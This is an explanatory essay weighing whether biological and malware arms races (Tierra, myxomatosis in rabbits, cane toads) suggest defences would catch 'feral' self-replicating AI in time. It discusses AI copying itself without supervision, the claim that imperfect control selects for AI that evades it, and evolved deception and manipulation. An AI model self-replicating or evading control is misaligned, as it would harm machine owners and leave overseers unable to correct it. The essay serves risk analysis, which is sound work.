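# Does the way ecosystems adapt to new replicators reassure us about runaway AI?

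## The argument that ecosystems catch up with new replicators

A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, such as an organism, a virus, a computer worm (malicious software that spreads between machines by itself) or an AI agent that copies itself. A replicator that enters a new ecosystem often multiplies fast at first, because nothing there has adapted to it. Then hosts that happen to resist it leave more offspring than hosts that don't, predators learn to eat it, and people develop a drug or a patch (a software update that closes a security flaw). These are all counter-adaptations, which are changes in an ecosystem or its defenders that reduce a replicator's spread or harm.

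The speed of a counter-adaptation, and the losses defenders suffer before it takes hold, depend heavily on whether it evolves or is designed. When defences evolve by natural selection, many defenders must die or fail to reproduce before the resistant ones become common. People or machines can also design defences, such as drugs and patches, and these can in principle arrive before many defenders have died.

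Some people who worry about AI fear a runaway AI replicator, meaning an AI agent that copies itself, or the model it runs on, to other machines without a human directing each copy. Others think this fear is overdone, partly because of history. Living things have faced new replicators for billions of years, and computer users have faced them since the 1980s. In both cases defences emerged, and life and the internet have survived.

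### Kurzweil's answer to Bill Joy

In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called in *Wired* for researchers to give up whole fields of work on self-replicating technology. He feared designer pathogens first, then molecule-sized robots that multiply like a cancer, then machines more intelligent than people. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) took most of these dangers seriously, and he expected that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But he rejected Joy's remedy, partly on the basis of recent history.

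Kurzweil pointed to the history of the computer virus, a self-replicating entity that had not existed a few decades earlier. When viruses first appeared, people feared that they would grow sophisticated enough to destroy the networks they infected. The networks survived, which Kurzweil credited to an "immune system" that had developed in response. He put the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people get from computers and communication links.

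One objection is that computer viruses, unlike pathogens, do not kill people. Kurzweil thought this strengthened his point. He argued that because computer viruses are seldom deadly, more people are willing to write them and everyone else is fairly relaxed about stopping them, whereas people would respond far more forcefully to something lethal. He repeated the argument two years later in a discussion printed as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), predicting that efforts against lethal man-made replicators would be "hundreds of times more intense".

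That claim is about effort, though, and a great effort can still come too late. Kurzweil also gives no source for the tenth of a percent. Even an exact figure would be an average over the years so far, which is a poor basis for predicting the worst year still to come.

Kurzweil drew only "a small measure of comfort" from the example, and he did not propose to rely on immune responses alone. He supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would not build physical entities that can replicate in a natural environment. He also liked a design called the Broadcast Architecture, in which a replicator has to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. Both measures would stop a replicator from getting loose in the first place.

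### Boudry's arms race

The Belgian philosopher Maarten Boudry has applied the same reasoning to AI. His essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which also appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, mostly argues that today's AI systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to copy and which to discard. But he finds it plausible that some will one day "go feral" and reproduce without supervision, by accident or because somebody malicious lets them loose. He uses the arms-race argument to explain what would happen then.

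Boudry considers computer viruses the closest existing thing to a feral AI. Someone who writes a new virus has a temporary advantage because defenders have not yet recognised the threat, and some viruses alter their own code to stay ahead of antivirus software. But defenders update their protections "long before every computer in the world is infected". He says the contest has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and in the comments under the essay he calls it a "decades-long natural experiment" in self-spreading software. He expects security experts to track down feral AIs in the same way, with help from well-behaved AIs.

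His second line of evidence is biological. Parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and predators rarely eat all their prey. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that viruses often become less lethal over time and that arms races rarely end in permanent victory for one side.

The biological evidence mixes two mechanisms. In one, the defenders change, as when hosts become resistant or users install patches. In the other, the replicator changes, because a parasite that kills its hosts too quickly runs out of places to live, and milder strains outlast it. This second mechanism works only where the replicator needs its host alive. In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel argues that an early escape might even be the best case, since it would stir people to build detectors and other countermeasures, and since parasites that wipe out their hosts do badly. But he means an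 escape that happens "while AI still depends on us". An AI replicator that needed machines and electricity but no people would not face the same selection pressure to become milder.

Boudry also notes two exceptions to his rule. The first is a "fast takeoff", in which a rogue AI with a slight edge improves itself so rapidly that it wins before anyone can respond. He thinks this very implausible, given how every other kind of evolution has gone. The second, mentioned in a footnote, is that human hunters drove several species of large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. Boudry sets this aside because it matched a uniquely intelligent species against "several large and dumb animals", whereas feral AIs would face domesticated AIs. That may be right, but the hunters could change their methods within a lifetime, while the animals could adapt only over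 many generations and died out. His reassurance therefore depends on domesticated AIs being able to adapt about as quickly as feral ones.

### The premises, and two different conclusions

Put as premises, the argument runs as follows.

- Pressure: a harmful new replicator creates pressure for countermeasures.
- Response: countermeasures arise.
- Timing: they arise before irreversible loss, meaning damage that a later defence cannot undo, such as an extinct species or destroyed data without a backup.

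Hardly anyone disputes the pressure premise. The response premise holds often but not always, since some species have died out without becoming resistant to what killed them. The argument depends most on the timing premise, which its proponents support least. Boudry writes "before long", and Kurzweil writes that the immune system has been "largely effective", but neither gives a time for any single outbreak.

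The argument also has two possible conclusions, which are easy to confuse. The weak conclusion is that the replicator will not drive its hosts extinct. The strong conclusion is that it will not cause a catastrophe either, meaning enormous and permanent harm. The fact that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts supports only the weak conclusion. A disease that kills nine in ten of a population and leaves resistant survivors still fits that pattern.

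Boudry draws the weak conclusion when he writes that feral AI "would not spell the end of the world", and the strong one when he predicts that experts will find feral AIs "before they can cause widespread harm". The only support for the strong conclusion is the record of malware. In the later essay he grants that a virus "can still wreak plenty of havoc along the way", which presumably also matters to someone who wants to know whether to fear AI replicators.

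### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry was answering *Evolvable AI*, a paper published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026 by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They consider AI systems that could themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and distinguish two settings. In a "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction, as a farmer does with cattle. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Müller and his colleagues argue that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

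Their main challenge to the idea that defenders catch up is that any imperfect control selects for replicators that escape it. Suppose a measure deletes 99 of every 100 copies of a replicator, and the copies differ slightly in ways that their own copies inherit. The survivor is likely to be one that the measure handles badly, and the next generation descends from it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, cites bacteria that resist antibiotics and pests that resist pesticides as the biological models. The mechanism requires heritable variation, so a computer worm that copies itself exactly does not evolve, although its author may release a new version.

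Boudry accepts this point entirely. He writes that if AIs went feral, they would probably be very hard to stamp out, because every attempt would favour the ones that evade it. He disagrees about what would happen next, which he thinks would be a long stalemate, and about whether AIs are close to going feral.

Much of the dispute is about the second question. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that AI evolution so far resembles domestication, which need not favour selfish traits. Müller and his coauthors reply that farmers select for traits such as milk yield that don't affect whether the farmer stays in charge, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which does. Boudry points to chess programs, which have surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control. Chess is an easy test for his side, however, because a program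 that improves at chess gains no skill that would help it spread, while an agent that improves at programming does.

They also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are easy to copy, and thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors choose which versions to keep. To Müller and colleagues, this looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry compares it to the history of dogs and crops, which many thousands of people bred in different directions without a central plan. He regards an AI that a criminal selects for attacking computers as a tool bred by a bad person. That distinction matters for assigning blame, but it would matter less to people whose computers are infected.

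In July 2026, Boudry published a condensed version of his essay in PNAS as a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. The original authors replied the same month. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, lack of certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective prevention. They argue that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves, which they see as a step that makes the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry responds that precaution means losing the technology's benefits, and that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for millennia.

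One experiment bears on whether breeders get what they want. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put populations of twenty AI agents through 25 rounds of arithmetic. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their standing instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one whose instructions were reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another market charged agents for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote but did not penalise mistakes. Accuracy there fell to 10% as instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread.

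The agents never learned the rules of their market and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. When the experimenters removed agents at random as a control, accuracy drifted upwards, though not by a statistically significant amount. Selection for low cost therefore ruined accuracy, which nobody had meant to change. This supports Müller's side on the narrow point that controlled breeding can go wrong. It has no bearing on escape, since the experimenters controlled every copy. They also chose the task because they already knew that models that write less make more arithmetic mistakes.

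Both sides agree that uncontrolled Darwinian evolution of AI would be dangerous, that imperfect control would select for AI that resists it, and that the release of self-replicating AI agents should be banned or tightly restricted. They disagree largely about how close that danger is, which is hard to settle while nobody has said how to measure it. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) make this complaint about the breeder and ecosystem categories.

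The reply in PNAS does not address whether defenders would catch up in time. Both sides expect an arms race if AIs go feral. Boudry finds this reassuring because he thinks such races rarely end in total victory. Müller and his coauthors want regulation to avoid "a harmful coevolutionary arms race". Whether the race would be harmful, and how harmful, depends on timing, which neither side measures.

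### Tierra: parasites and immunity in software

Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, provides some evidence that biological precedents apply to software. Ray placed a self-copying program of 80 machine instructions in a block of computer memory. Random errors altered some of the copies, and when the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted old or defective programs. Ray set no further goal. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to arise had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the original.

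The newcomers included parasites, short programs that had lost their own copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. Hosts then evolved defences. According to Ars Electronica, immune hosts do not store their own size and location in memory. A parasite that runs their code loses its own size and location, and fails to copy itself. The immune host has to measure itself again before every replication, which takes extra time. In some runs, parasites got round the defence by also measuring themselves again.

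Other hosts captured the processor time of any parasite that ran their code. Ray (1996) reports in *hyper-parasites* that these programs could rapidly eliminate parasites.

Tierra is good evidence that counter-adaptation does not require biological organisms, but it is much less reassuring about timing. A series of images by Ray shows one such arms race from start to finish. At first, hosts are very common and parasites are rare. In the second image, parasites are very common, hosts are rare, and immune hosts have appeared but are also rare. The immune hosts then spread and push the parasites towards extinction. The defence worked, but most of the original hosts had disappeared before it became common.

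The hosts' victory did not always last either. In *immunity*, a page of his account of Tierra, Ray writes that hosts "occasionally" develop immunity and that parasites "generally return after a time", so the advantage alternates. Tierra also ran in a block of memory that contained nothing anyone would mind losing, and Ray could start another run if one ended badly.

### Damage time and response time

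Testing the timing premise on a real case requires two durations. Damage time runs from a replicator's arrival to the loss one wants to avoid. Response time runs from the same arrival until a defence is widespread enough to make the replicator's numbers fall. The defenders avert the loss if the response time is shorter than the damage time. Otherwise the loss happens, even though a defence eventually arrives and the ecosystem later looks stable.

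Both depend on how fast the replicator grows. While nothing checks it, its numbers follow the formula

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d)

Here N0 is the starting number, t is the time elapsed, and d is the time the replicator takes to double its numbers. If a worm has infected 100 machines and doubles every day, defenders who need ten days to respond will face 102,400 infected machines (100 × 2^10), while defenders who need five days will face 3,200 (100 × 2^5). Halving the response time cuts the number of infected machines by a factor of 32.

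A change in the doubling time has just as large an effect.

| Doubling time | Infected when the response takes 5 days | Infected when it takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | about 570 | 3,200 |
| 1 day | 3,200 | 102,400 |
| 12 hours | 102,400 | about 105 million |

The same numbers recur along the diagonals because only the ratio of response time to doubling time matters. So a defence that was quick enough for one replicator may be too slow for another that doubles ten times as fast, unless the defenders also respond ten times faster.

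Solving the formula for time gives the damage time. If the unacceptable loss occurs at L infected machines, the damage time is d × log2(L/N0), where log2(L/N0) is the number of doublings from N0 to L. With 100 infected machines at the start, daily doubling and a limit of 50,000, the damage time is about nine days, so the five-day response is in time and the ten-day response is about a day late.

The weak and strong conclusions also use different values of L. For "no extinction", L is the total number of hosts. For "no catastrophe", it is much smaller, so the damage time is shorter and the defenders have a harder task. But the higher limit gives them little extra time if the spread is unchecked. Going from one percent of all machines to all of them takes fewer than seven doublings, which is less than a week for the worm above. Boudry's remark that defenders respond long before every computer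 is infected could therefore be true of the number of computers and still leave defenders only a few days to spare.

Some replicators do their damage in other ways. A program that erases files on arrival does irreversible harm with its first copy if the files have no backup. A slow infection may spread for years before its hosts sicken, in which case the losses continue after the spread has stopped. In such cases the damage time has to be worked out from the history of the outbreak.

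#### Why growth levels off

No replicator doubles for ever. As it spreads, more and more of its attempts to copy itself reach hosts that it has already infected, and growth slows. The simplest model of this is the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N0 − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

K is the total number of hosts available. Suppose that 200,000 machines have the flaw that the worm needs. After five days the curve gives about 3,150 infected machines, nearly the same as unchecked doubling. After ten days it gives about 67,700 instead of 102,400, and after fifteen days about 188,500. By then growth has almost stopped because the worm has almost run out of machines to infect, even though nobody has defended against it. So a fall in new infections towards zero is not by itself evidence that an ecosystem has adapted.

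#### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure whether a replicator is spreading with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new copies or infections that each existing one causes. The replicator grows when R is above 1 and declines when it is below 1. Suppose each infected machine infects one more machine a day until its owner cleans it ten days later. R is then 10, at least while nearly every target is vulnerable. Defenders can bring R below 1 by cleaning each machine within a day of infection, or by patching more than nine in ten of the vulnerable machines so that more than nine in ten attempts fail. They usually do some of both.

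So the response time ends only when enough hosts have the defence to push R below 1, which may be long after somebody finds a cure or publishes a patch. For an evolved defence, the corresponding wait is the number of generations a rare resistant type takes to become common.

A defence can also stop working if the replicator changes. R then rises above 1 again, and the defenders need a new response. Organisms find such changes through random mutation, which is slow, but an AI replicator might not have to rely on chance. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that design their own descendants, and expects those changes to be strongly directed. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research likewise notes that evolving AI could pass on what it has learned. Defenders can also design and learn, so both sides speed up. The pace of biological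 arms races is therefore a doubtful guide to the pace of one with AI.

### Looking back from ecosystems that survived

Survivorship bias also weakens the historical record as evidence, because only survivors can read it. Imagine a thousand planets where each new replicator has an even chance of killing every creature able to write history, and another thousand where the chance is one in a million. Far fewer historians survive in the first group, but every historian in either group finds that no replicator has ever killed everybody on their planet. Because they would find this however great the danger had been, they cannot infer from it alone which kind of planet they live on.

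A milder version of the same problem affects the rule that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. A parasite that lives on only one species dies out if it wipes out that species. Biologists who survey living hosts and their parasites will therefore find only pairs that have managed to coexist, and coexistence will seem normal. To correct the count, they need records of extinct species, but a small frog or beetle that died out ten thousand years ago has usually left none.

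The bias hides only losses that remove the observer or the evidence. A worm that permanently wrecked the internet would have left people to report it, so Kurzweil and Boudry can fairly count the absence of such a worm as evidence. Selection can also make new replicators look more dangerous than they typically are. Most of those that arrive somewhere new and die out go unnoticed, so a list of famous outbreaks overrepresents the disasters.

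Survivorship bias is least likely to affect cases in which a replicator did serious and permanent damage, within living memory, to a species or network that people were already watching. In these cases, researchers can look up when the replicator arrived, when the defence took hold, and what had been lost by then.

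## Myxoma virus in Australian rabbits

The strongest biological case for the argument is the myxoma virus, which Australian scientists released in 1950 to control rabbits. It killed almost every rabbit it infected, and people kept deliberately spreading it for years, but the rabbits still evolved substantial resistance within about a decade. The evidence is unusually good because scientists kept frozen samples of the original virus, and laboratory rabbits belong to the same species as the wild ones. Researchers could therefore measure changes in the virus and in the rabbits separately.

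### The first summer

Most of Australia's wild rabbits descend from a small group that arrived from Britain in 1859. By 1950 there were probably hundreds of millions of them. Myxoma virus comes from South America, where it gives a forest rabbit, the tapeti, a harmless skin tumour. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, a disease that spreads through the whole body. The strain released in Australia killed about 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, usually within 10 to 12 days.

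Kerr, Liu and colleagues recount in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (2015) that earlier field releases had failed in dry country without the mosquitoes that carry the virus. Between March and November 1950, researchers infected rabbits at five sites in the Murray Valley, and the virus again seemed to die out. It reappeared in December and crossed much of south-eastern Australia within one summer. Floods had allowed mosquitoes to breed in normally dry areas, and landholders probably helped the virus spread by moving infected rabbits.

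Some places lost 99% to 100% of their rabbits. Observers at the time guessed that tens of millions had died. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) gives the toll as "tens if not hundreds of millions". Nobody had counted the rabbits beforehand, so these figures are rough.

The epidemic subsided by April 1951 because cooler weather reduced mosquito numbers and few susceptible rabbits were left. It returned in the spring. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, the virus took about five years to spread across the rabbit's entire Australian range.

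### How the virus became milder

A mosquito picks up myxoma virus on its mouthparts when it probes an infected rabbit's skin and leaves some behind when it probes the next rabbit. The virus does not multiply inside the mosquito, so transmission depends on how much virus is in the skin and how long it stays there. The original strain reached high concentrations quickly but soon killed the rabbit. Mutants that killed more slowly gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. Very mild strains spread poorly because the rabbit's immune system soon controlled them. In laboratory tests, mosquitoes transmitted the virus best from rabbits infected with a strain from the class that kills 50% to 70% of rabbits without resistance.

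Slightly milder strains dominated in the field within two years, even though people continued to release the original strain. These milder strains still killed 90% to 99% of infected rabbits, and most field strains from 1951 to 1980 killed 60% to 95%. Boudry's observation that viruses often become less lethal holds here, but selection made the virus milder only as far as that helped it spread, and the disease still killed most of the rabbits it infected.

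Even this modest change let the rabbits adapt much faster. If 100 out of 10,000 rabbits escaped infection by luck, the original strain would leave about 20 survivors among the other 9,900, so most of the next generation's parents would be lucky rather than resistant. A strain that kills 90% would leave 990 survivors, and they would make up nine in ten of the parents.

Field surveys showed a similar shift. Marshall and Fenner (1958), in *Studies in the Epidemiology of Infectious Myxomatosis of Rabbits*, report that in districts with severe outbreaks, an average of 35% of the rabbits that survived the first epidemic had antibodies, which showed that they had recovered from the disease. The average rose to 90% after the second epidemic and 100% after the third. They also note that many males that survived the original strain were sterile, and argue that resistance would have developed very slowly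 if that strain had remained the only one. On this account, the rabbits' evolved defence depended on the virus becoming milder first.

### How the rabbits became resistant

To measure resistance, Marshall and Fenner caught young wild rabbits between epidemics and raised them in the laboratory until they were about four months old. They excluded rabbits that were immune from an earlier infection and injected the rest with KM13, a slightly weakened strain. They always used the same stored batch, so any change in the death rate had to come from the rabbits. They chose KM13 because the original strain killed so many rabbits that small differences in resistance would not have shown up.

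The best series comes from Lake Urana in New South Wales, where nearly every rabbit caught the disease each year. Marshall and Douglas (1961) added the final group in a later part of the same *Studies*.

| Year of capture | Epidemics at the site so far | Rabbits tested | Died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory rabbits | none | 93 | 89% |
| 1953 | 2 | 41 | 88% |
| 1954 | 3 | 116 | 80% |
| 1955 | 4 | 31 | 45% |
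| 1956 | 5 | 35 | 54% |
| 1958 | 7 | 142 | 26% |

After two epidemics the rabbits were hardly more resistant than rabbits that had never been exposed to the virus, and most of the improvement came later. The sharp drop in 1955 may be partly due to chance, because the group was small. Researchers had also released a highly lethal French strain at the lake the previous summer, and Marshall and Fenner suggest it may have left only the most resistant rabbits alive.

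The fall to 26% applies only to KM13. Marshall and Douglas also injected partly resistant rabbits from two other districts with the original strain, which killed 37 of 43 in one group and 18 of 20 in the other. Survival had risen from about 2 in 1,000 to more than 100 in 1,000, a large gain for so few generations, but a rabbit that caught the original virus would still probably have died.

Resistance also rose unevenly. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) combined Australian tests covering 45 years. Resistance rose quickly for about ten years, barely changed for another ten to fifteen, and then rose again after people introduced European rabbit fleas to help spread the virus.

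In Britain, where the virus arrived in 1953 and fleas were already its main carriers, tests in 1966 found only slight resistance. By 1976, nearly 80% of rabbits from the same location survived a strain comparable to KM13. British rabbits, though the same species, took between 13 and 23 years to reach the level of resistance that rabbits at Lake Urana reached in about seven. Cooke and his coauthors think that flea-borne outbreaks may have killed so many infected rabbits that most survivors had never caught the disease and had no special resistance to pass on.

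### Resistance that was already there

Natural selection works much faster if some animals already carry useful genes. Suppose one rabbit in 1,000 has inherited resistance that raises its chance of surviving an epidemic from 10% to 50%. Each epidemic then multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary rabbits by five, so resistant rabbits become the majority after five epidemics. If only one rabbit in a million is resistant at the start, this takes nine epidemics. If none are, resistance can't spread until the right mutation occurs, which may never happen.

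Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel adaptation of rabbit populations to myxoma virus*, looked for such genes in 152 rabbits from Australia, France and Britain. About half were museum specimens collected between 1856 and 1956, before or soon after the virus arrived, and the rest were modern. For each country, the researchers listed the 1,000 genetic variants whose frequency had changed most. Ninety-two variants were on more than one list, and for 87 of them the same version had become more common in every country whose list included the variant.

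A separate statistical analysis identified 193 variants that selection had probably favoured, and 93% of them were already present in the historical specimens. Of the variants that showed selection in all three countries, 84% were already present. These percentages may be too low, since a sample of 75 historical rabbits could easily have missed a rare variant. Much of this variation existed in continental Europe more than 800 years ago, and rabbits carried it to Britain and later to Australia.

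Only three of the 193 variants had completely replaced the alternative in any modern population, and Alves and colleagues conclude that resistance comes from many genes, each with a small effect. One of these genes makes an interferon, a protein that helps cells resist viruses. In cell cultures, the version that selection had favoured slowed a weakened myxoma virus more than the other version did, although neither slowed the full-strength virus.

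The size of the population also helped, because even a crash of about 99% in some places did not noticeably reduce the rabbits' overall genetic diversity. A rarer species could have lost its useful genetic variants along with most of its members.

### How the virus became more harmful again

The virus kept evolving after it had become milder and the rabbits had become resistant. In *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017), Peter Kerr's team injected unresistant laboratory rabbits with the original virus and with strains from the 1950s and the 1990s. Most of the 1990s strains caused a highly lethal collapse of the immune system, similar to septic shock. Bacteria spread through the rabbits' bodies, often without the usual skin lesions or fever. Some of these strains killed faster than the original virus.

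Kerr and his colleagues later tested viruses collected from 2012 to 2015. In their first trial, three of the five strains killed every rabbit, a fourth was nearly as lethal, and the fifth was considerably milder.

The same pressure that once favoured milder strains can explain this reversal. A resistant rabbit quickly controls a mild strain, so mosquitoes have little chance to pick it up. A harsher strain lasts longer in such a rabbit and spreads better. Alves and colleagues point out that such resistance, which slows a virus inside its host without preventing infection, favours more harmful viruses. Müller and his coauthors fear a similar mechanism in AI, in which imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Andrew Read, who co-wrote the 2017 study, warned in Penn State's *Viruses up their game in arms race with immune system* that vaccines and other artificial defences could have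 the same effect if they do not completely stop transmission.

These experiments used unresistant rabbits to compare the viruses fairly, so they do not mean that wild rabbits are again dying at the 1950 rate. In a partly resistant laboratory line, the recent strains were less deadly. Cooke and colleagues also doubt that the rabbits and the virus simply evolved in response to each other, since resistance rose in steps and the second step followed the introduction of fleas. They note that nobody had measured resistance in wild rabbits for almost 30 years, so it is hard to know which side has gained more since the 1990s.

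### What survival cost

Rabbits came nowhere near extinction in Australia, even though the virus killed 99.8% of those it infected and people kept reintroducing it. This strongly supports the weak conclusion. Losses from the disease also shrank over time. In Britain, according to *Myxomatosis* (1992), it killed 99% of rabbits from 1953 to 1955 but only 12% to 19% of the wild population in the 1970s, partly because only about a quarter of rabbits were catching it by then.

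The case gives much less support to the strong conclusion that there will be no catastrophe. Myxomatosis cut rabbit numbers in Australia by more than 90%, and Kerr and colleagues cite an estimate from the early 1990s that put the population at perhaps 5% of its former level in farming areas and 25% in the drier rangelands. By the damage-time test, the response came too late to prevent a collapse. Whole districts lost most of their rabbits in a single summer, while clear resistance took about four epidemics to appear at Lake Urana. Australian farmers welcomed the collapse, but it would count as a disaster in a species we wanted to protect.

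### Whether AI replicators and their defenders would meet the same conditions

A rabbit generation takes about a year, and in much of Australia the outbreaks eased in the cooler months, when mosquitoes were scarce, so survivors could breed before the next epidemic. A host that takes decades to mature, such as a chestnut tree or a human, could not have adapted this quickly. Computers don't breed, so they can't evolve defences this way, but their owners can install designed defences on machines already in use, which might take only days. However, an AI replicator spreading over the internet would not have a seasonal lull.

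The condition about numbers is hard to meet, even though there are billions of computers and some would presumably survive almost any outbreak. If 1% of a few hundred million rabbits survive, those millions can breed and repopulate a continent. But computers can't breed, so people would have to restore a hospital network or power grid that had only 1% of its computers working, perhaps with damaged systems.

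Computers also have less of the variation that helped the rabbits. Machines that run the same software have the same flaws, although differences between operating systems and settings may protect some of them. And an immune machine does not produce immune offspring. The closest equivalent to the rabbits' existing genes is a defence prepared in advance, such as a patch, or a backup that the replicator cannot reach. Such a defence could work faster than natural selection did, provided it covers the method the replicator uses.

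Myxoma virus spread less well when it killed rabbits too fast, so its success depended on the rabbit's survival. An AI replicator that disabled its host machines would have a similar problem, and if its copies varied in heritable ways, selection would probably favour those that kept the machines running. But a replicator can steal money from the machine's owner or attack other computers without harming the machine it runs on, so selection to preserve the machine would not reduce that damage.

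## Cane toads in Australia, and how often invaders decline

Myxoma virus became milder because it spread best from rabbits that stayed alive for a while. Cane toads don't depend on the animals they kill, which are mostly predators that try to eat them. One Australian snake seems to have evolved within about 20 generations to leave toads alone. But one large lizard has still not recovered at most of the sites toads have invaded, some as long as 80 years ago.

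### A poison that local predators had never met

In 1935, researchers working for the sugar industry brought about a hundred cane toads to Queensland, hoping they would eat the beetles that damaged sugar cane. The toads failed to control the beetles but bred and spread. Within eighty years they occupied more than 1.2 million square kilometres, according to *Constructing an Invasion Machine*. That is about five times the area of the United Kingdom.

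Glands behind the toad's head release bufadienolides, poisons that act on the heart. No native Australian animal makes these poisons (*Choosy cannibals*), so selection had never favoured predators that could tolerate them. Most Australian predators die within minutes of trying to eat a toad, according to Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024) in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*. Snakes were especially vulnerable. In *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, Phillips and Shine (2006) count more than 49 snake species at risk, almost all of them poorly equipped to survive the dose they would likely get from a toad.

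### Which predators declined

The best long-term evidence comes from two species of monitor lizard. Earlier studies had found that yellow-spotted monitors, which live on tropical floodplains, decline by more than 90% after toads arrive. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, looked for signs of recovery at 24 tropical sites, some free of toads and some that toads had occupied for up to 80 years. They found none at most of the invaded sites. They also surveyed lace monitors at 21 sites along the east coast and found that toads had made little difference there.

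Pettit and colleagues suggest that the two species fared differently because of what else there was to eat. Cats, farming and changes in fire patterns had probably already wiped out most small mammals in the tropics. The surveys recorded about twelve times as many small mammals on the east coast. In the dry season, yellow-spotted monitors also hunt around shrinking pools, where toads gather. The few places where these monitors remain common after an invasion tend to have plenty of other food, such as turtle eggs or farmed fish. However, the lizards were also abundant at toad-free sites where the surveys found few mammals, which doesn't fit this explanation well.

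According to the survey's statistical model, tropical sites invaded long ago had about 70% fewer toads than recently invaded ones. So toad numbers apparently fell sharply over time, but most of the lizard populations did not come back.

Some populations of freshwater crocodiles fell by 65% to 77%, while others, especially those that rarely hunt on land, seemed unaffected. Toads have also reduced populations of quolls, small marsupial carnivores. Reports of massive declines in red-bellied black snakes are only anecdotal, although these snakes provide the best evidence of an evolved defence.

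### How black snakes adapted

Phillips and Shine collected 12 black snakes from areas that toads had occupied for 40 to 60 years and 12 from areas that toads had not reached. They offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad with its main poison glands removed. Every snake ate the frog. Six of the snakes from toad-free areas also ate the toad, but none from the occupied areas did.

The researchers then gave 41 snakes a non-lethal dose of toad poison and measured how much it slowed their swimming. Snakes from areas with toads slowed down less, and the longer toads had been in an area, the less its snakes slowed down.

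Individual snakes might have learned to avoid toads or built up a tolerance to their poison, so Phillips and Shine tested both possibilities on snakes that had never met toads. Sixteen snakes ate a mouse or lizard laced with enough poison to impair their movement for more than a day, and then went on eating the same kind of prey. Phillips and Shine then tested tolerance in these snakes and four others. Ten snakes received four smaller doses of poison over several weeks, and they became no more resistant than the ten that received water. The most likely explanation is therefore that snakes with an inherited tendency to eat toads died, and the others left more offspring.

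The main weakness of the feeding test is that it used only two localities for each group, and the toad-free ones were both further south, so older regional differences might explain part of the result. Changes in body shape make this less likely. Snakes swallow their prey whole, so a snake with a small head for its size cannot swallow a toad big enough to kill it. In his thesis, *Evolution and impact of invasive species*, Phillips found that two vulnerable snake species had larger bodies and relatively smaller heads where toads had been present longer, while two species that toads threaten less had hardly changed.

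A black snake generation takes about three years, and toads had been in Australia for 67 years, so the snakes adapted in fewer than 23 generations. Those at the sites in the feeding test had between 13 and 20 generations to adapt. This is quick for evolution, and it reduced the harm to snakes, but it didn't lower the toads' reproduction number, because snakes that ignore toads leave them free to breed.

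A species can have many generations to adapt and still not recover. Yellow-spotted monitors can mature in a year, so Pettit estimates that some populations have had up to 80 generations with toads, about four times as many as the black snakes in the feeding test. Most have still not recovered.

### Predators that learn

Other predators can adapt within a lifetime. Lace monitors in areas with a long history of toads avoid eating them, and *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* reports that crocodiles living alongside toads came to avoid them in under eight years. Some predators eat only the less toxic parts of dangerous prey, one of the ways native animals can cope with an invader listed in *Choose your meals carefully if you need to coexist*. Evolution and learning can also work together. Fish that live with toads learn to avoid them better than other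 fish do, according to *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*.

A predator can learn to avoid cane toads only if it survives the first one it eats. A large adult toad usually kills a crocodile of any size. Once toads start breeding in an area, there are many small ones, which carry less poison and may make a predator sick without killing it. Predators therefore tend to meet the most dangerous toads before the ones they could survive and learn from.

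### The toads evolved too

While predators were adapting, the toads were getting faster. Their invasion front advanced 10 to 15 kilometres a year at first and later more than 60, according to *It is lonely at the front*.

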